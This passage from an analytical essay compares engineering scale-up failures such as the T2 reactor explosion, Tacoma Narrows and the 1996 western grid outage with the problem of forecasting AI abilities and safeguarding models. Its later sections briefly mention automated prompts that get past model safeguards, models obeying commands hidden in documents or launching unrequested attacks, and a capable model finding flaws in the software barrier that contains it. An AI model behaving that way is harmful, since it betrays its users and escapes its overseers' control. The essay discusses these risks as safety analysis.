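| Inverse Scaling Prize tasks | Parameters and compute | Often better scores than larger models | Little about which errors would grow | Declines untested; reversals closer to unknown | Nothing yet for the reversals |
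| Cyber abilities, 2026 | General ability and tokens per attempt | Rare successes by earlier models | A measured trend over time | Partly untested; size of the jump largely unknown | Harder tests, for part of it |

Two of the six engineering cases and two of the four AI cases are labelled partly "unknown", but ten cases are far too few to show a difference between the fields. The labels also depend on how long people have searched for precedents. Historians have had decades to find the forgotten bridge failures that justify labelling Tacoma Narrows "unapplied", while some AI surprises are only months old.

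### Steady causes and disregarded warnings

In several of the engineering cases, a quantity moved steadily towards a threshold while the people in charge watched a different one. T2's chemist watched the yield of small batches, which did not show how fast a large vessel could lose heat. Visitors to the Millennium Bridge could see the sway but not the falling damping. On the western grid in 1996, generators were running out of capacity to support the voltage. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) reports that Bonneville's operators did not fully realise this and had few tools for measuring it.

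GPT-3's addition fits part of this pattern, because accuracy per digit rose well before whole answers were right. But a reactor has no stable temperature above a certain Semenov number, while accuracy per digit has no comparable threshold. Some abilities involve a faster change inside the model, but researchers have seen this mainly in much smaller models.

People disregarded the warnings for different reasons. At T2, they dealt with each overheated batch as it happened. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the company never halted production to investigate. Its earlier written procedures included opening the water valves fully if cooling failed, but the version in use in December 2007 had no instructions for that emergency. Tanker owners had warnings, but nobody had connected them. According to Barreto, intensive surveying within the oil industry showed that unexplained tanker fires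 were not rare.

The western utilities had investigated their warnings but failed to act on the results. According to PNNL, the grid entered a region of instability on 10 August that planners had "essentially forgotten".

PNNL also says that nobody could have predicted the chain of events in the final hours. Both statements can be true, because engineers could have measured how little damping was left without knowing which equipment would fail next. Similarly, an AI developer may be able to forecast that a model will write working exploits without knowing who will use them or when.

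AI has fewer clear examples than engineering of people explaining away a warning. More often, nobody had measured the early signs precisely enough, as with the sums that smaller GPT-3 models occasionally got right.

### The scale-ups that went well

The table includes the engineering cases because something failed in each one. Many companies have enlarged reactors or bridges without trouble, but investigators rarely write reports about those projects. Leaving out the successes makes warnings look more informative than they are.

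Suppose companies enlarge 1,000 plants and five of them fail. Four of the five had earlier warnings, but so did 300 of the 995 successful plants. Someone who reads only the accident reports finds warnings in 80 per cent of cases. Yet a plant with warnings has a 1.3 per cent chance of failing (4 in 304), compared with about 0.14 per cent for one without (1 in 696). The warnings are worth investigating because they multiply the risk by about nine, but 300 of the 304 investigations would involve plants that were not going to fail.

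The same selection affects the evidence on AI. Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tasks on which larger models did worse, and Wei and colleagues looked for jumps. AI researchers can partly correct for this by running a whole collection of tests and counting those that show nothing unusual, as Wei and colleagues did with BIG-Bench. The Chemical Safety Board's list of reactive accidents has no matching count of reactions that companies scaled up safely.

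### The case that AI is only less studied

Engineers took much longer than AI researchers to learn how to predict the effects of size. Galileo explained in 1638 why enlarged ships broke, but Froude did not develop his method for testing model hulls until the 1870s. Wind destroyed a suspension bridge in 1818, and Scanlan and Tomko published their method for measuring flutter on model decks 153 years later. GPT-3's ability to add numbers surprised people in 2020, and OpenAI published a successful forecast of coding performance three years later.

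Much of the theory that engineers needed already existed in another field. Thunderstorm researchers knew how splashed water becomes charged, and aircraft engineers could calculate flutter in wings. Language model researchers have likewise borrowed item response theory from educational testing. Other useful theory may exist in fields that nobody has yet connected to AI, though nobody can give an example until someone makes the connection.

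Forecasters also seem to improve with practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes forecasting competitions for real money run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley. Forecasts made in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. The next year's forecasts were much more accurate. Two rounds are weak evidence, since progress in the second year may have been easier to predict, but such an improvement would be less likely if progress were impossible to forecast.

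Some of the ignorance about AI also comes from secrecy. Outsiders who find GPT-4 or Mythos Preview unpredictable may lack information that the developers have.

The best reply is that long study does not guarantee good predictions. Physicists had studied static electricity for centuries, yet in 1979 Hughes told marine engineers that research gave no reason to expect the "historically unpredictable nature" of static electricity to change. PNNL warns that people tend to underestimate how complex the behaviour of a large power grid can be. It says that a growing grid may acquire characteristics that smaller ones lack, and that engineers still understand some events poorly even when the physics is simple. One example is slow voltage collapse, in which grids have gradually failed despite operators' efforts to save them.

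Knowledge about bridges also accumulates, because steel and wind behave as they did in 1940. Developers, by contrast, replace language models within months and change how they build them. Some findings have lasted, such as the smooth fall in loss since 2020, but others have not. For example, Zhang and colleagues fitted a ceiling to older models' scores in difficult mathematics, and newer models kept exceeding it. More study will help most where new models resemble those already studied.

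### The case that AI is less predictable

One argument that AI is inherently harder to predict is that AI researchers lack dimensionless numbers for abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) compares jumps in AI test scores with phase transitions such as the freezing of water. A single quantity, such as temperature, typically drives a physical transition. The "scale" on the horizontal axis of an AI graph stands for a huge body of interdependent text, billions of interacting parameters, or both. Two models at the same scale can differ in almost every other respect.

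Buckingham's theorem let engineers reduce six of the quantities that affect a ship's drag to three numbers, but only after they had listed those quantities. A similar list for arithmetic would need to include whatever properties of the training text teach a model to add, and nobody knows how to measure those. The Froude number works for ships from any yard, whereas loss, the nearest equivalent so far, is a good guide to scores only among models trained on the same mixture of text.

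A second argument is that nobody can write down a finite list of abilities to forecast. CSET points out that forecasters cannot predict an ability they did not think to measure. Krakauer and colleagues add that no theory predicts which tasks a model will manage just by getting larger and which require its internal structure to change.

Engineers' lists of possible failures were also incomplete. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed even though it was strong enough for every force its designers had considered. But bridge failures all involve forces, movements and materials, which engineers can measure in common units. AI abilities such as programming, persuasion and chemistry have no common unit, apart from general indexes that hide the differences between them.

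A better reply is that safety requires forecasts of only a few dangerous abilities, and companies had named cyber attacks as one of them long before the 2026 results. But a named ability can still be hard to measure. CSET cites an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that tested whether a language model helps people plan biological attacks. Groups with and without a model spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans. The model did not seem to help, but nobody has an obvious, smoothly improving measure, like accuracy per digit, to predict when a later model would help.

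Developers also change their data and training methods between sizes, so a fitted curve may describe a kind of model that they no longer build. Bridge designers made a similar change when they replaced deep trusses with shallow girders. Hughes gives the example of the Royal Navy, which by 1979 was building minehunters of glass-reinforced plastic. Unlike steel, this material does not let electric charge drain into the sea. He warned that such hulls made traditional precautions obsolete, which was unrelated to the size of the ships.

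Developers can avoid this difficulty by keeping the method fixed, as OpenAI did for its GPT-4 forecasts, but if they did so for long they would give up improvements that competitors adopt. Methods can also change after training. CSET notes that asking a model to reason step by step can make it much better at mathematics, so a forecast that was right for one way of prompting may be too low for another.

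### Testing the full-size model

AI developers have one large advantage over bridge builders, because they can test the finished model before anyone depends on it. They can copy it, run it a million times in isolation and decide not to release it. A bridge's owners can test it with lorries or volunteers, but only after paying to build it, and they cannot create a dangerous wind. Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview's cyber abilities before offering the model to selected partners. Failing to forecast an ability matters less for the decision to release a model if a test will find that ability in time.

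However, a test can detect only what it is designed to measure. CSET says that evaluations can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. An automated search might find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards even if a person could not. Evaluation can also be slow. The RAND experiment on biological attacks took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and carry out.

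Even a perfect test for a known danger cannot show that the failure rate is zero. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. If a developer sees no harmful answers in 10,000 test conversations, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million user conversations a day would produce about 3,000 harmful answers daily. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which is unlikely if some users are trying to cause harm.

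Full-size tests reduce the damage a poor forecast can do, but they don't improve the forecast. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after training has to protect the model immediately, whereas one that predicted it could have prepared.

### An ability becomes a hazard through use

The comparison between AI and engineering has so far treated two different kinds of event as equivalent. A bridge that collapses stops doing what its designers wanted, while a model that learns to add or to write exploits gains an ability, usually one that some customers want. Wind alone can bring down a weak bridge, but an exploit causes harm only if someone or something aims it at a target whose defences are too weak.

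Hughes describes how the danger from static electricity similarly depends on the surroundings as well as the voltage. People often pick up a charge on dry days, and the mild shock from a metal door handle can be amusing. The same person, charged to about 4,000 volts, could set off an explosion in a ship's paint store, where solvent vapour fills the air.

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. In an invented example, a model raises that chance from 1 to 2 per cent, and cheap copies raise the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000. Successful attacks rise from 1 to 200. If defenders use the same model to repair flaws, and this cuts the chance of success to 0.2 per cent, the number falls to 20. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of it would not have shown whether to expect 20 successful attacks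 or 200. CSET says more generally that predicting a model's effect on the world may be even harder than predicting its test scores.

Some AI results are much closer to engineering failures. A model that obeys a command hidden in a document, or carries out attacks nobody asked for, is not doing what its user wanted. In these cases the developer needs to know what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. The best evidence on how such errors change with model size comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where scores reversed direction without warning as models grew.

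Pairing abilities with failures also makes AI look worse than a fairer comparison would. Forecasting a model's test score is more like forecasting a ship's speed, which engineers have done well from towing-tank tests for 150 years, and the Tacoma Narrows collapse is more like a model's harmful behaviour. AI forecasters do worse in both comparisons, for different reasons. Engineers have a theory of similarity for ships, but forecasters have none for abilities, and a model's harmful behaviour often depends on what people ask it to do.

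### What "emergence" has to do with forecasting

Steinhardt, whose 2022 essay on emergence influenced Wei and colleagues, used examples from outside AI, such as uranium, in which a chain reaction starts only when enough of the metal is in one place. He argued that qualitative changes were becoming more common in AI, so people who extrapolate trends should expect them to break. He listed four such changes: cheap data storage around 1995, enough computing power for deep networks around 2015, few-shot learning in 2020, and the 2021 discovery that some networks suddenly start to generalise long after memorising their training examples.

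Four dates are weak evidence for an accelerating pattern, just as five bridge failures were weak evidence for a thirty-year cycle. Steinhardt acknowledged that his list probably favoured recent and striking examples. His uranium example also shows that a sharp change can be predicted. The amount of uranium needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction depends on the balance between neutrons produced throughout the volume and neutrons lost through the surface, much like the heat balance in a chemical reactor. Physicists estimated that amount before anyone had assembled that much uranium.

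Krakauer and colleagues object to calling sudden or unexpected gains "emergence". They reserve the word for cases where a new, simpler description of the whole system becomes possible and still predicts its behaviour, whether or not the change is abrupt. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by its pressure and flow without tracking each molecule.

Emergence in this sense makes forecasting easier. Krakauer and colleagues point out that nobody needs quantum mechanics to build a bridge. Engineers could calculate the critical crowd size for the Millennium Bridge because a few quantities, such as mass and damping, summarised everything relevant about its steel. Researchers have no such summary for most language model abilities, so they have to rely on trends in scores.

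The models might contain such a summary. Researchers trained a network only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. If the network's later moves depend on that representation, someone could predict them from the board without examining every parameter. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete because a later study described the network's method as many separate rules of thumb.

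They also separate systems whose order arises from many simple, similar parts, such as crystals, from systems that absorb structure from a complicated environment. Language models belong to the second group. If the training text already contains the method for adding numbers, then the data has, in a sense, programmed the model to add. A computer program may not work until its last line is written, but its sudden success isn't emergence. This seems right, but a forecaster still has to predict when a model will have learned the last piece it needs for an ability to appear.

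Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, ask whether evidence could ever refute common claims about scale. They separate two hypotheses:

- The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error falls as a power law when compute increases.
- The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls.

Measurements can refute the weak hypothesis. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 across different tasks, so doubling the compute cuts the error by 5 to 22 per cent. They say the hypothesis would be false if the error stopped falling. That test needs some care, because a scaling law with a floor also predicts that the error will eventually level off.

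They argue that nothing could refute the strong hypothesis, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model shows no new abilities, a supporter can say that they will appear in the next one. Petroski's prediction of a bridge failure around 2000 had a similar weakness.

If an ability counts as emergent only when nobody can predict it, every successful forecast removes an ability from the group. OpenAI's coding forecast then cannot count as evidence that emergent abilities are predictable, however accurate it was, because the definition alone settles the question. It is more useful to choose a specific ability and ask how far ahead and how accurately someone forecast it.

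Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register exact predictions in advance and use several kinds of metric. They also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in a model. A person's scores on different reasoning tests tend to rise and fall together, which suggests a common underlying ability, but a model's scores may not. This is a serious objection to giving a model an IQ, but it matters less for a hacking test, because researchers can check directly whether an exploit works.

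### Claiming to have found every hazard

A hazard analysis produces a list of hazards. A completeness claim is the claim that this list includes every hazard that matters. Nobody can prove this by inspecting the list, but analysts can estimate how much is missing.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The same arithmetic works for hazards. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and a second, working separately, finds 15, of which 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If its 15 hazards are also 60 per cent of the total, the total is 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two have not been found.

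The estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams studying tank washing in 1968 might have produced almost identical lists of hazards, but both would probably have missed the charged slug of water.

Familiar failures are also hard to anticipate in combination. In a grid with 1,000 lines and generators, about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three could fail together. The 1996 outage involved more than three failures. PNNL notes that the number of combinations makes it hard to study a grid's conditions in advance, and that engineers too often assume their models are correct.

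Engineers therefore claim only that their analysis covers conditions within stated operating limits, such as a maximum temperature. The Chemical Safety Board says that a hazard analysis during development, which T2 never did properly, helps to set these limits. The limits may need to change as evidence arrives. Safety at Sea International reports that the International Chamber of Shipping reviewed and amended its early guidelines on the atmosphere in tanks during washing.

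Engineers can also increase size in stages and check the results of each stage before the next, but T2 enlarged its batches with no recorded analysis. Staged increases help only if someone measures the right quantity, such as a footbridge's damping instead of its sway.

The third method is protection that works whatever starts the trouble, such as inert gas in a tanker or a rupture disk set to burst early in a runaway reaction. Such protection supports a safety claim only if it is in service. On the western grid, controlled separation would have cut the lines through which the oscillations spread. PNNL calls this the last line of defence against widespread oscillations, but the scheme was out of service, so the grid broke along random boundaries.

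Operating limits only partly carry over to general-purpose models. A developer can limit who uses a model, which tools and networks it can reach, and how many tokens it uses on a task. Developers can also limit how many agents (models that act over many steps) run together, which is another kind of scale, as METR's August 2026 report on OpenAI's agents illustrates. Limits on subject matter are harder to define, because people can describe the same dangerous task in many ways. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't enforce any of these limits.

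Increasing scale in stages carries over better to AI. A developer can save copies during training, test each one, and release the finished model to a small group first. Each stage needs to be small enough for warnings to be reliable across it. Snell and colleagues' method gave warning over at most a fourfold increase in compute, so a hundredfold increase would take at least four stages. A year-long test is also of little use when stages are a few weeks apart.

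The hardest safeguard to copy for AI is one that works regardless of cause. Every fire in a tanker's tanks needs oxygen, so replacing the oxygen with inert gas is enough to prevent one. Harm from AI has no single ingredient that can be removed. Cutting a model off from the internet can stop it from attacking other computers, but not from giving a user dangerous advice. Blocking all its answers would prevent that but make the model useless, whereas a tanker can still carry oil with inert gas in its tanks.

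The strength of a protection may also depend on the ability it has to contain. Oil vapour cannot burn in a tank with 8 per cent oxygen, however large the tank is. But a model that gets better at finding flaws in software is also more likely to find one in the software barrier around it. A completeness claim based on such a barrier would need fresh testing with each more capable model.
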